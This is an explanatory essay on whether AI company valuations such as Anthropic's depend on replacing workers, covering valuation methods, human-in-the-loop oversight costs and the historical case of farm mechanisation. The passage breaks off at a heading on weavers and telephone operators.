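# Do AI company valuations depend on replacing workers? Scientific work, people in the loop and the value of labour

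## How a company's price can depend on whether workers are replaced

AI labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the best known are Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors value these companies very highly. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion as it prepared its 2026 stock-market listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. The labs' models do a growing share of skilled work, including scientific research, but mostly with people still directing them and checking the results. Economists, investors and commentators disagree about whether these two facts are compatible. Some argue that AI which still needs people cannot replace enough of them for the labs to earn enough to justify their valuations. Others answer that AI could need people and still replace most of them, as happened in farming,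 that it can make money without replacing anybody, or that it will eventually not need people at all. The disagreement involves both finance and labour economics, and the two sides often use the same words for different things.

### From future profits to today's price

A company's valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth. Investors calculate it from the share price or, if the company is not yet listed, from the terms of its last funding round. The textbook method for working out what the valuation should be is discounted cash flow. Aswath Damodaran (2025), a finance professor at New York University, defines the value of an asset as the present value of the cash investors expect from it over its life, discounted at a rate that reflects the risk.

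Discounting is compound interest in reverse. An investor who wants 10 per cent a year will pay $100 today for $110 next year, or for $121 the year after. To that investor, a company that earns $10 billion every year for ever is worth $100 billion. If the company earns nothing for its first ten years, it must earn about $26 billion every year after that to be worth the same $100 billion today. Damodaran points out that a company with early losses can still have a high value if its later profits are large enough to outweigh them. Strictly, investors discount the cash left after tax and reinvestment, which can be well below accounting profit at a company that is still building data centres. Analysts also start from today's price and calculate the yearly revenue that would justify it, called the break-even revenue.

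"Expected" here means an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose investors see two futures for a lab. In one, firms buy its models as tools, out of their software budgets, and the lab earns $10 billion a year. In the other, the models replace workers on a large scale and the lab earns $100 billion a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the first future is worth $100 billion and the second $1 trillion. An investor who gives mass replacement one chance in five would pay $280 billion, and over 70 per cent of that price comes from a future the investor thinks unlikely. So a company's price can depend on workers being replaced even if investors don't think it will happen. The price is also sensitive to the odds, and falls by nearly a third if the chance of mass replacement drops from one in five to one in ten.

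Bankers often price a new listing by looking at similar companies instead. They see what multiple of revenue or earnings investors pay for those companies and apply it to the new one, which Damodaran calls relative valuation. Euronext reported in August 2026 that the reference points for Anthropic included Palantir, a software company that traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue. Such a comparison still relies on a forecast, because anyone who pays 53 times revenue for Palantir is also counting on profits a long way off.

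### The size of the market

Large future profits require a large market, so companies selling shares like to describe one. The total addressable market, or TAM, is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. It is not a sales forecast, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, but companies use it to justify the gap between what they earn now and what they want investors to pay.

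The size of an AI company's potential market depends on what the company counts. Anthropic was preparing to show investors a figure of more than $30 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan recounts. It reached that figure by counting the work its models could do. It could instead have counted business spending on enterprise software, which the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), puts at almost $1.5 trillion a year outside China. The twentyfold difference is mostly wages. Ordinary business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them outright, so its makers competed for companies' software budgets. A company whose model drafts a contract or writes a program from start to finish can compete for the money that would have paid the lawyer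 or programmer.

Even on those terms, the number is a high upper limit on revenue. No company wins every customer. Sellers also have to charge less than the wages they replace, because an employer who pays a clerk $50,000 a year won't switch to a machine that costs the same. Where rivals offer something similar, the price may have to be far lower. So if AI took over $30 trillion worth of today's work, its sellers would collect only part of that. However, the limit applies only to work that people already do for pay, and AI might also do things that nobody was ever hired to do.

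Estimates of total addressable market (TAM) have a poor reputation. In 2019 Uber put its own at $6 trillion by valuing all the world's travel by private car and public transport. Damodaran, in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), calls TAM a "gaming tool" for founders and bankers, and describes a $22 trillion estimate for xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, as "more hallucination than estimate". He still asks how big the market is, because a company's value depends on how much it can sell. In his account, the market for AI is largest in scenarios with significant job losses, including losses of high-paying jobs.

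### Four meanings of a worker's value

If the largest possible markets consist of wages, then the price of an AI lab depends on what happens to the value of human workers. "The value of human workers" can mean at least four things, and one can change without the others.

The most familiar measure of the value of labour is the hourly wage. Another is the number of jobs, meaning how many people employers want at that wage. The wage bill is pay per worker multiplied by the number of workers, and it is the money that companies selling replacement technology compete for.

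Economists also use the labour share, the part of all income that goes to workers, with the rest going to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and company shares. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Estimating the US labor share*, calculates it by dividing the compensation workers earn in a period by the output of the same period. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* breaks the ratio into its parts:

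labour share = (wage × quantity of labour) ÷ (price of output × quantity of output)

Workers have historically received about 60 per cent of output, though the recent trend is disputed. On the official US series, their share fell from nearly two-thirds in the 1950s to about half today, but DiSalvo and York argue in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income* that this series makes the share look lower and less stable than it is. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If workers receive between half and 60 per cent of that, total pay worldwide is between $60 trillion and $72 trillion, and a $30 trillion market for Anthropic equals more than two-fifths of it.

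The last meaning is what one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. It can be tiny even when workers as a group are indispensable. Similarly, a modern economy couldn't run without transistors, but one more transistor is worth almost nothing. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has shrunk.

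A made-up firm shows how much these measures can differ. It processes insurance claims with 100 employees, each working 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour. Its output is worth $10 million a year after it pays its suppliers. Then it buys an AI service, for $2 million a year, that drafts every claims report. It keeps 40 experienced people to check the drafts and pays them $45 an hour, because good checkers are hard to find. Faster service brings in more business, and the firm's output rises to $12 million a year after it pays all its suppliers, including the AI lab.

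| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $30 | $45 |
| Jobs | 100 | 40 |
| Wage bill | $6 million | $3.6 million |
| Output after paying suppliers | $10 million | $12 million |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% |

Both an optimist and a pessimist about human labour could accurately cite this firm. The wage has risen by half, but the number of jobs has fallen by 60 per cent and the labour share has halved. The table doesn't show whether the firm could sell more reports than 40 checkers can handle. If it couldn't, a forty-first checker would add nothing. Yet if one of the 40 walked out and nobody could cover, the firm would lose a fortieth of its output, worth about $300,000.

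The lab's $2 million can also be interpreted in two ways, because either the $2.4 million the firm saved on wages or the extra $4 million it took in before paying the lab would cover it. Much of the argument over the labs' valuations is about whether AI revenue comes mainly from saved wages or mainly from extra output.

This example covers only one firm, and the 60 people who left will look for other work. Imas gives the example of telephone operators, who lost their work to machines between 1920 and 1940 and found other jobs at lower pay. Wages can therefore rise for the workers who stay and fall for those who leave. The labour share does not show this difference because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns, it counts a chief executive's pay and a low-wage worker's pay alike.

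### Tasks, jobs and the person in the loop

The claims firm automated drafting but still had people do the checking. Most automation looks like this, because machines take over tasks, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. Imas gives the example of a doctor, who sees patients but also fills in insurance documents and makes phone calls about drugs. AI could take over the paperwork and the calls, and the doctor would still see patients. But the number of doctors would depend on how much of the work was left and how many more patients came.

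The work left for people is often oversight. A human in the loop is a person who must direct, check or approve an AI system's work before anyone uses it. Technology executives like the phrase because it reassures people, but Axios found in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that it could refer to quite different arrangements. The AI may be an assistant that waits for instructions. It may work alone and hand over to a person at key moments, such as when a website asks for payment details. Or a person may see only the finished work.

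Engineers have sorted such arrangements into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch, and so is outside the loop as defined above.

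These levels describe who is in charge. For jobs and wages, the more useful measure is how much human time each unit of output needs, and the two can diverge: an approver whom the agent interrupts every ten minutes costs far more than one it interrupts once a month. Take an office that produces 2,000 reports a year, each of which takes ten hours by hand. That is full-time work for ten people. Now let AI write the reports:

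- If a person has to approve every step, and this takes five hours a report, the office needs five people.
- If a person only checks the finished report, in one hour, it needs one.
- If a person supervises 100 systems at once, and each system finishes a report in an hour, the whole year's output takes 20 hours of human time.

All three offices have a human in the loop. The claim that AI "still needs people" can therefore be true whether a company keeps half the jobs or practically none, so anyone who uses it to draw a conclusion about valuations also has to say how many hours of human work remain. Minimal supervision can also lapse into none. Feng and colleagues list, among the open problems for approvers, how to keep them from losing attention and giving meaningless approvals.

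People may stay in the loop even where AI could do the work. Imas argues that customers will pay more for some services because a human takes part, as when a doctor delivers a diagnosis in person. The human is then part of what the customer is buying, and a better model does not replace that part. Nobody knows how large this part of the economy could become, and Imas says the data to estimate it do not exist.

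### Why scientific work is a revealing case

Scientific labour is the paid work of research, from choosing questions to running experiments, analysing, writing and checking. It is skilled and expensive, so it belongs to what Damodaran calls the premium end of the AI market, where products can replace highly paid labour. AI has also advanced quickly in research. In 2025, Feng and colleagues already placed the research system The AI Scientist at the observer level. But people still mostly choose the questions and judge the answers, so research can show what the remaining human work is worth once the rest becomes cheap. AI labs have a further stake in research because it is how they make their own product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a business plan built on "closing the loop", or having AI do the work of improving AI. On his reading, Anthropic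 told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

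## The argument that AI which still needs people cannot justify the prices

Sceptics of the labs' valuations often start from the person in the loop. If people will always have to direct and check AI, they argue, then AI is a tool, and toolmakers have never earned the kind of money that investors now expect. Asia News Network's *The bubble risk in the AI investment boom* (2025), a column by a professor of strategic management at the University of Toronto, makes nearly the whole case in one place. It has four premises:

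1. Today's prices make sense only if the labs' revenue grows to a large part of what the world pays in wages.
2. The labs can earn that much only by replacing workers.
3. AI that needs a person in the loop does not replace workers.
4. AI will go on needing a person in the loop.

The argument is that AI will go on needing people, and that AI that needs people doesn't replace workers. If AI doesn't replace workers, the labs can't earn revenue on the scale of wages, and their valuations are too high. The argument is valid, which means only that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

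The argument also works only if "replace workers" means the same thing throughout, and it is easy to slip between two meanings: removing everybody from a line of work, and cutting the hours that employers pay for. The insurance firm that bought an AI service let 60 of its 100 employees go and kept 40 to check the drafts. In the first sense, the AI replaced nobody there, but a lab can still earn a lot by charging the firm out of the 60 salaries it no longer pays. In the second sense, the labs may well need to replace workers, but the firm's AI did exactly that with 40 people still in the loop. Only the second sense has much to do with revenue, so the sceptic has to show that checking and directing AI will take up most of the hours it saves, not just that somebody will still be there.

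### A market made of wages

The best-known evidence that AI company prices depend on wages is Anthropic's estimate of a $30 trillion market, which the company reportedly based on the work its models could do. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that this approach lets the company count the value of all the human labour its models could in theory replace in fields such as law, accounting, engineering and outsourced office work. For a product that writes code from start to finish, Brunicki said, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

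Many people found the figure implausible, and Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called it absurd. SpaceX had recently estimated its own market at $28.5 trillion. The Next Web complained that each company in this line had stretched the definition of its market until the number "stopped constraining anything".

It is also unclear how much the $30 trillion figure affects the price. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat it as a kind of mission statement and to build their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts, current markets and upcoming products. He said they will focus more on nearer targets, such as the company's reported ambition to reach almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. The figure is good evidence of how Anthropic wants investors to see the company, but weaker evidence of what they assume when they buy the shares.

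Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, left the share price blank, but *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports of a target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Mowshowitz gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The target is therefore 22 to 30 times revenue, and investors who pay it must expect enormous growth. Anthropic evidently expects it too. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, whom Fried quotes, counts $637 billion of computing commitments in the filing, which is more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic owes some of that money whether or not it uses the computers.

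So far, customers pay Anthropic very little compared with what they pay their staff. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. For a company with expenses of $20 billion a year, that is under $20 million. The analyst Ben Bajarin took the filing as a sign of plenty of room to grow: "We are so early." A sceptic could say that these customers pay so little because they are buying a tool.

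In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran estimates that Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion a year to justify a $2 trillion valuation if the AI market takes ten years to mature. That is only about 2 per cent of what the world's workers earn, but four-fifths of what businesses outside China spend on enterprise software. The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about one company. A sceptic would do better to say that the price requires more revenue than software budgets are likely to supply. Those who reject the premise altogether reply that the labs can justify their prices with far less revenue than talk of a $30 trillion market suggests.

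### Tools, workers and "the big money"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has suggested that tools could never earn as much as workers because people have to operate them. In a speech quoted by Asia News Network, he said the market for the software industry's earlier tools, such as Excel and web browsers, was "only so large" for this reason. He sees AI as different because it consists of "workers that can actually use tools".

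A firm with 500 accountants will buy at most 500 copies of an accounting program, and it won't pay more for a copy than the value of the time it saves one accountant. If a program does the accounts by itself, its maker can charge for the work, and the number of accountants no longer limits sales. Huang has an obvious interest in the larger market, since his company sells the chips that AI runs on. But the Toronto professor, who thinks Huang is wrong about what AI is, agrees that this market is much larger, and estimates that successful toolmakers have earned "orders of magnitude" less than AI would earn if it really replaced labour, which means at least a hundred times less. Investors who value a toolmaker as if its product will replace workers will therefore pay far too much.

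Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, makes a similar claim, although he fears that AI will replace workers. In an interview with Bloomberg TV's *Wall Street Week* on 31 October 2025, he said that the obvious way to make money from AI investments, aside from charging fees for chatbots, is to replace workers with something cheaper, according to Ma (2025). Wilkins, in *Grazie Godfather*, quotes him from the same interview as saying that the big companies are betting on massive job replacement because "that's where the big money is going to be".

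The exception for chatbot fees matters because if fees alone could bring in enough, nobody would have to be replaced. If a billion people each paid $20 a month, the whole industry would take in $240 billion a year, a fifth of what Damodaran thinks Anthropic alone would need. So Hinton is probably right that individual subscriptions won't be enough.

Hinton also made a stronger claim, that "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor", which looks doubtful a year later. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, leaving out the shares it gives its staff and some charitable donations. Including those costs, it had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. The figures in the filing don't separate customers who cut staff from those who didn't, but a lab can evidently come close to breaking even on revenue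 that is tiny next to the world's wages. Hinton's argument is therefore more convincing about earning trillions than about whether AI companies must replace workers to make any money.

Hinton was describing a bet, and he doesn't claim to know how it will turn out. In August he said again that the technology giants are "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers", but he also said that, ten years out, "We have no idea what's going to happen" (Fore, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*). Much of the profit that investors are paying for is at least ten years away.

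The reply to the second premise is that customers can pay for AI out of the extra output it brings them, so a lab could earn a great deal even if its customers kept all their staff.

### The cost of checking

In an Asia News Network column, a professor argues that AI can't replace workers as long as somebody has to judge what it produces. Models are excellent at some tasks and fail unexpectedly at others, and users still don't have a shared understanding of which tasks are which. A person therefore has to decide what errors are tolerable and whether to accept each result. The professor concludes that, for now, AI is more like a tool that needs a skilled operator than like a worker.

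The column puts no price on this checking, but it is easy to see how the price could matter. Suppose that a person checks every report an AI writes, catches every bad one and rewrites it by hand. Then:

human hours per report = hours to check it + (share of reports that fail × hours to write one by hand)

In the earlier example, ten office workers write 2,000 reports a year by hand, spending ten hours on each. If their labour costs $50 an hour, each report costs $500. The table shows what happens when AI writes all the reports, first when they are easy to check and then when they are hard.

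| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to check one report | 1 | 6 |
| Reports that fail | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| Human hours per report | 2 | 9 |
| Staff the office needs | 2 | 9 |
| Most the office would pay for AI, per report | $400 | $50 |

The AI writes every first draft in both cases, but its seller can charge eight times as much where checking is easy. Where checking is hard, it may require a senior employee who costs $100 an hour. Each report would then cost $750, and the office would be better off without AI. Any errors that the checker misses add to the cost.

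Some kinds of work are harder to check than others. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. But someone checking whether a summary of medical research leaves out an important study has to know the research, and may need almost as long as it would take to write the summary. The sceptic's argument is persuasive when checking takes that long, but it fails for the easy reports, where eight of the ten jobs disappear even though a person still reads every page.

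The professor's own account allows for this. In it, the one who judges is "always a person", but that person may be a customer, an ordinary employee or one of a group of engineers who build the decisions into a product. Engineers who set a product's rules once can settle millions of later decisions, so people would have made all the important judgements, but making them would provide hardly any paid work.

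The column also cites early labour-market evidence suggesting that experienced workers with good judgement are becoming more valuable in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, while entry-level workers may find it harder to compete. The professor concludes that AI is complementing workers, not replacing them. That may be true of the experienced workers, but the same pattern would appear at the insurance firm, where the best checkers got a rise and most of their colleagues lost their jobs.

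The reply to the third premise is an example from farming, where farmers still run the farms but machines now do most of the work people were once paid to do.

### Patel's wage test

The fourth premise is about the future. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) proposed using the labs' revenue to judge how close AI is to not needing people. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel argued that companies would be willing to spend trillions a year on AI if it were as capable as these workers. He estimated that the labs' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of what it should have been if that were so, and concluded that the models were "nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers".

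Patel dismisses as "cope" the objection that companies take years to adopt any new technology. He thinks human-level AI would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky, whereas a company could run another copy of a model that had already done well. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, and Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants manage to join a new economy immediately.

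The Toronto professor disagrees with Patel, arguing that general-purpose technologies always take longer to pay off than investors hope because companies have to reorganise themselves to benefit. If that is the main reason revenue is low, low revenue is poor evidence that AI needs people. Patel's answer works well for an AI that could join a company like a new colleague, but less well for one that could do the job only after the company had changed how it stores its records or who approves what.

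Another weakness of the test is that revenue depends on price as well as ability. Patel expects competition to stay fierce, with the three leading labs changing places every month or so. If all three sold human-level AI, they might undercut one another until it cost little more than the computing it used. They would then fail the test even though AI was doing most of the world's desk work. Patel's own later example of transistors illustrates this problem, since they multiplied while computing's share of the economy shrank.

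The gap was probably never as large as he said, and revenue has also grown a lot since he wrote. One ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of roughly $9 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to Nolan. By the end of July 2026 the rate had passed $65 billion. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, Anthropic's revenue rose from about one 3,300th of their pay to one 460th in seven months. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45 per cent over three months. The labs are still far from earning trillions, but if the test is sound, AI became much more useful in 2026.

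Patel thinks people will be needed for some time because models don't learn on the job as people do. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that AI developers could easily train a model to solve. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and it wouldn't be worth training a model for that laboratory's slides, then again for its next small task, and so on. A human assistant just picks these things up. Most jobs involve a hundred such things a day, and they change from day to day.

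Patel cites the labs' spending as evidence. They were buying practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that the labs wouldn't need to teach these skills in advance if they expected their models to learn them on the job soon.

But Patel doesn't think any of this is permanent. He expects AI that can fully automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs within a decade or two, and says he is "explosively bullish" about the long term. For 2030, he predicts revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, though models will still be unable to do some knowledge work. Although Patel is supposedly a pessimist, this forecast is consistent with Anthropic's reported goal of almost $200 billion in sales.

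His timetable makes it hard to use his test against the valuations. An investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year will pay 39 cents today for a dollar of profit in ten years, and 15 cents for a dollar in twenty. Even at those discounts, large enough profits could justify a high price now if AI stopped needing people in 2040. The fourth premise therefore has to hold for decades, and evidence about what models can't do this year gives it only limited support. The reply to this premise is that people will eventually leave the loop, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's own business plan as depending on this happening in AI research.

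## The reply from farming: few people in the loop, and few jobs

Farming is the usual counterexample to the claim that AI can't replace workers as long as people must direct and check it. American farmers still decide what to plant and when to harvest, but farming's share of the country's workers fell from 41 per cent in 1900 to 1.9 per cent in 2000 (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). People who make this comparison accept that AI will continue to need people, but deny that it will need very many.

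The software developer Pieter Levels applies the comparison to his own trade in *A tractor is a great parallel to AI*, on his website levels.io. He agrees with programmers who expect AI to make their lives easier, but writes that "a company might need 10x or 100x less devs". He isn't sure whether the work will become more advanced, so that companies need as many programmers as before, but notes that this "didn't happen with agriculture".

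In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Northwestern University economist Jones (2026) is more optimistic about workers. At least 80 per cent of American workers farmed in the eighteenth century, and machines took over nearly all of that work, but real income per worker is now about 25 times higher. However, he writes that the sales and stock-market values of the companies that make the machines are "tiny portions of the overall economy". Farming may therefore show that AI can eliminate most of the jobs in a line of work without showing that the labs are worth what investors pay for them.

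### More land for each farmer

In 1850, a farmer with a walking plough who planted corn by hand spent 30 to 35 hours on an acre that yielded about forty bushels, or roughly 50 minutes a bushel. By 1945, a bushel took six to eight minutes with a tractor and a mechanical picker, and by 1975 it took about two. Jones mentions a combine harvester that in 2001 could process a million pounds of corn in eight hours, or less than two seconds a bushel for the harvest alone.

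Machines took over farm work one task at a time. The first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902 and weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. Later models were much lighter and good for ploughing, but according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, they were too low and clumsy to weed between rows of growing corn. International Harvester solved that problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which stood high off the ground on small front wheels. Mechanical corn pickers arrived in the 1920s and cotton pickers after the Second World War. Livestock and fruit work took longer to mechanise because, according to Fortune's *The Machine and the Farm*, it needed more judgement and care than anyone had managed to build into a machine.

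Getting rid of horses also saved a lot of work. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, cite official figures for 1944 showing that tractors saved 940 million hours a year in the fields, compared with the period around 1920, and another 760 million hours of looking after animals. They also estimate that farm animals once ate the produce of about 22 per cent of all harvested cropland.

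Farmers used the time they saved to work more land. In a 1916 study of Illinois that Olmstead and Rhode cite, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had enlarged their farms, by an average of 120 acres. Little new land was available, so most of the added land came from other farmers. The number of farms fell by 63 per cent over the century, but the number of workers on each one hardly changed, from 2.1 in 1910 to 1.8 in 1960. Each remaining farm had about as many people in the loop as before, because the lost jobs were on farms that no longer existed. The same could happen with AI. If a few law firms used it to take their rivals' clients, those firms could keep all their staff while the rivals' staff lost their jobs.

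Farmers could have kept their jobs if people had bought enough extra food, but people can eat only so much. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) uses a standard estimate that a 10 per cent rise in income adds only 2 per cent to purchases of food. People also don't buy much more food when it gets cheaper, so bigger harvests mostly pushed down prices. If every farmer produces three times as much but customers buy only 50 per cent more, only half the farmers are needed.

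But the tractor explains only part of the decline. Farming's share of workers had already fallen to 21.5 per cent by 1930, when fewer than one farm in seven had a tractor. Much of the early fall came from growth in other industries, since the number of farm workers didn't peak until 1910. By Olmstead and Rhode's deliberately cautious estimate, the tractor accounts for 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment between 1910 and 1960. Levels's account, in which machines eliminated the jobs, leaves out the factories and offices that were hiring at the same time.

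### What the machines were worth

Steckel and White estimated how much poorer the United States would have been in 1954 without tractors, combines and other engine-driven farm machines. They imagined that somebody had bought up every such machine, along with the knowledge of how to build it, and that farmers had spent the money on horses and mules. The farmers would still have had the seeds and fertilisers of 1954, but they would have needed 382 million acres of crops instead of 329 million, because they had to feed the animals as well as people. If each state had used as many workers per acre as it did in 1909, they would also have needed 14.4 million full-time workers instead of 6 million.

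The extra 8.4 million workers would have had to come from factories and other goods-producing industries, where the average wage was $1.65 an hour. Those industries would have lost output worth $27.8 billion. After adding lost exports and a few smaller items, and subtracting the cost of tractor fuel, Steckel and White put the total benefit of the machines at $29.2 billion, or 8 per cent of national income. That is a large gain from one family of inventions, though much smaller than the overall rise in income per person, which had doubled since 1910.

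Olmstead and Rhode's estimate is much smaller. They credit the tractor with saving at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year by 1960, equal to about 1.7 million full-time workers. Their figure is lower partly because it leaves out the labour saved by harvesting machines, which Steckel and White include. Steckel and White also assume that farms without engines could not have used labour more sparingly than in 1909, which probably makes their figure too high, but they leave out some benefits, such as the better yields from planting and harvesting at the right time.

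Both estimates concern labour that the economy could use elsewhere. Steckel and White say the gain depends on other jobs being available for the people who leave farming. If the 8.4 million had stayed unemployed, the machines would have saved farmers money, but the country would have gained very little.

### What became of the people who left

Steckel and White count more than eight million workers who moved from farms to other employment. Many of them continued to live in the countryside. By 1954 almost half of the people who ran farms also had paid jobs elsewhere, and more than a million of them spent over 200 days a year at those jobs. Farmers who still wanted hired hands increasingly used them only at harvest time. About 9.6 million people still did some farm work in 1954, but there was only enough of it for 6 million full-time jobs. The fall in the number of farm workers therefore understates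 how much farm work had disappeared.

The people who stayed in farming did badly for a long time because too many farmers were producing too much food. At the imaginary insurance firm that bought an AI service, by contrast, the remaining checkers got a rise because good ones were scarce. Steckel and White describe a "large and long-lasting disequilibrium", in which farm wages remained well below other wages even for people with the same education. The economist Theodore Schultz concluded at the time that workers were leaving too slowly. In 1930, farming had 21.5 per cent of the workers but produced 7.7 per cent of national output, so the average farm worker's output was worth less than a third of the average worker's elsewhere.

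Farm households eventually caught up, partly by farming less and taking other work. Dimitri and colleagues report that by 2002 farm households' average income was nearly $8,000 above the national average, and 93 per cent of farms had income from work other than farming.

Change came more abruptly for cotton workers in the South. In 1954 cotton and tobacco were the only major crops that farmers did not harvest with tractors or tractor-based machines, so cotton growers still needed large numbers of pickers. Then the mechanical picker spread. By 1970 most of the South's rural workers had left, many of them African Americans, according to Heinicke and Grove in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*. Many people had stayed in work because machines couldn't do one task, and they lost that protection when a machine for it came into use.

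Across the United States as a whole, the change was slow. Farming's share of employment fell by about four percentage points a decade from 1880 to 1970, according to *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). Ninety years is long enough for much of the adjustment to happen between generations, as farmers' children take other jobs. The change was harsher in England around 1830, when threshing machines quickly took away the winter work that farm labourers relied on. Labourers rioted, smashed the machines and burned buildings. Jones notes that there was little or no rioting in areas with more jobs outside farming.

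### Who got the money

Consumers gained the most, because food became cheaper relative to other goods and families had more left to spend on other things. Landowners' gains are harder to judge. Tractors let farmers work more acres, but they also freed the land that had grown feed for horses, and Olmstead and Rhode think this extra land almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices. From 1933 the government supported farm prices and incomes, so politics as well as machinery affected how landowners fared after that.

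Machine makers received only a small part of the benefit. Olmstead and Rhode report that farmers spent about $2.2 billion on tractors in 1955. Of this, $0.7 billion was the net cost of new machines, $1.1 billion went on fuel and lubricants, and $0.4 billion went on repairs. The table compares this spending with both estimates of the labour saved, valued at the $1.65 an hour that Steckel and White use.

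| | Steckel and White, 1954 | Olmstead and Rhode, 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers saved | 8.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Value of their labour | $27.8 billion | $5.7 billion |
| New tractors, as a share of that value | 2.5% | 12% |
| Tractors, fuel and repairs, as a share of that value | 8% | 39% |

The first column slightly understates the manufacturers' share, because Steckel and White include the labour saved by combines and pickers, while the spending covers only tractors. Farmers spent roughly $9 billion on all vehicles and machinery, but that included cars and lorries. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that tractor makers collected more than about an eighth of the value of the labour their machines replaced. Farmers spent more on tractor fuel than on new tractors.

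An AI lab pays for the computing its models use, so its revenue is more like farmers' combined spending on tractors, fuel and repairs. Suppose Anthropic collected between 8 and 39 per cent of the value of the labour its models saved. To collect the $1.2 trillion a year that Damodaran thinks would justify its price, it would have to save customers $3 trillion to $15 trillion of labour a year. That is between a twentieth and a quarter of everything the world's workers earn, and Anthropic is only one of the labs.

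Competition kept tractor prices down. In 1922 Ford cut the price of its Fordson tractor from $625 to $395, and International Harvester was the only large rival to match it. Hundreds of firms had entered the business in the first two decades of the century, but by the early 1930s seven dominated it. Ford was not one of them. It had made 44 per cent of the tractors sold in the 1920s, but it left the business in 1928 to free factory space for a new car. An investor who correctly predicted in 1920 that tractors would replace horses could still have lost money by picking the wrong company.

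Profits were also unreliable. J.I. Case, one of the larger makers, earned an average of $3.6 million a year in the late 1920s and lost $700,000 in 1934, according to Time magazine. American tractor production peaked in 1951, and after that fewer and fewer farmers needed a first tractor. The USDA Economic Research Service's *The Farm Machinery and Equipment Industry* (1970) reports that the industry's after-tax profits ranged from 1.3 per cent of net worth in 1960 to just over 10 per cent in 1966, and were lower than in most other industries. In 1960 and 1961, shareholders' money would have earned more in short-term business loans. AI labs have an advantage here, because customers pay for as long as they use the models, whereas a farmer with a good tractor may not buy another for years.

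Jones has a more general explanation for the low spending on machines. When a machine is far better than people at a task, competition makes the task cheap, and most of the money goes to whatever remains difficult. A pound of corn now costs about 10 cents at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, mostly because people still have to do work such as driving the lorries and stocking the shelves. If Jones is right, a huge improvement in AI could replace many workers but bring only modest revenue to the companies selling it. In his account, an AI only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaced would be worse for workers, because customers would keep spending heavily on the machines while goods became only a little cheaper.

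However, a small share of a large economy can still be a lot of money. According to Jones, business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 per cent of American output. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is $1.2 trillion a year, the amount Anthropic would need. Thousands of firms share that money, but it shows that a technology can support some very valuable companies without taking most of the world's wages.

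### Weavers, telephone operators and human computers

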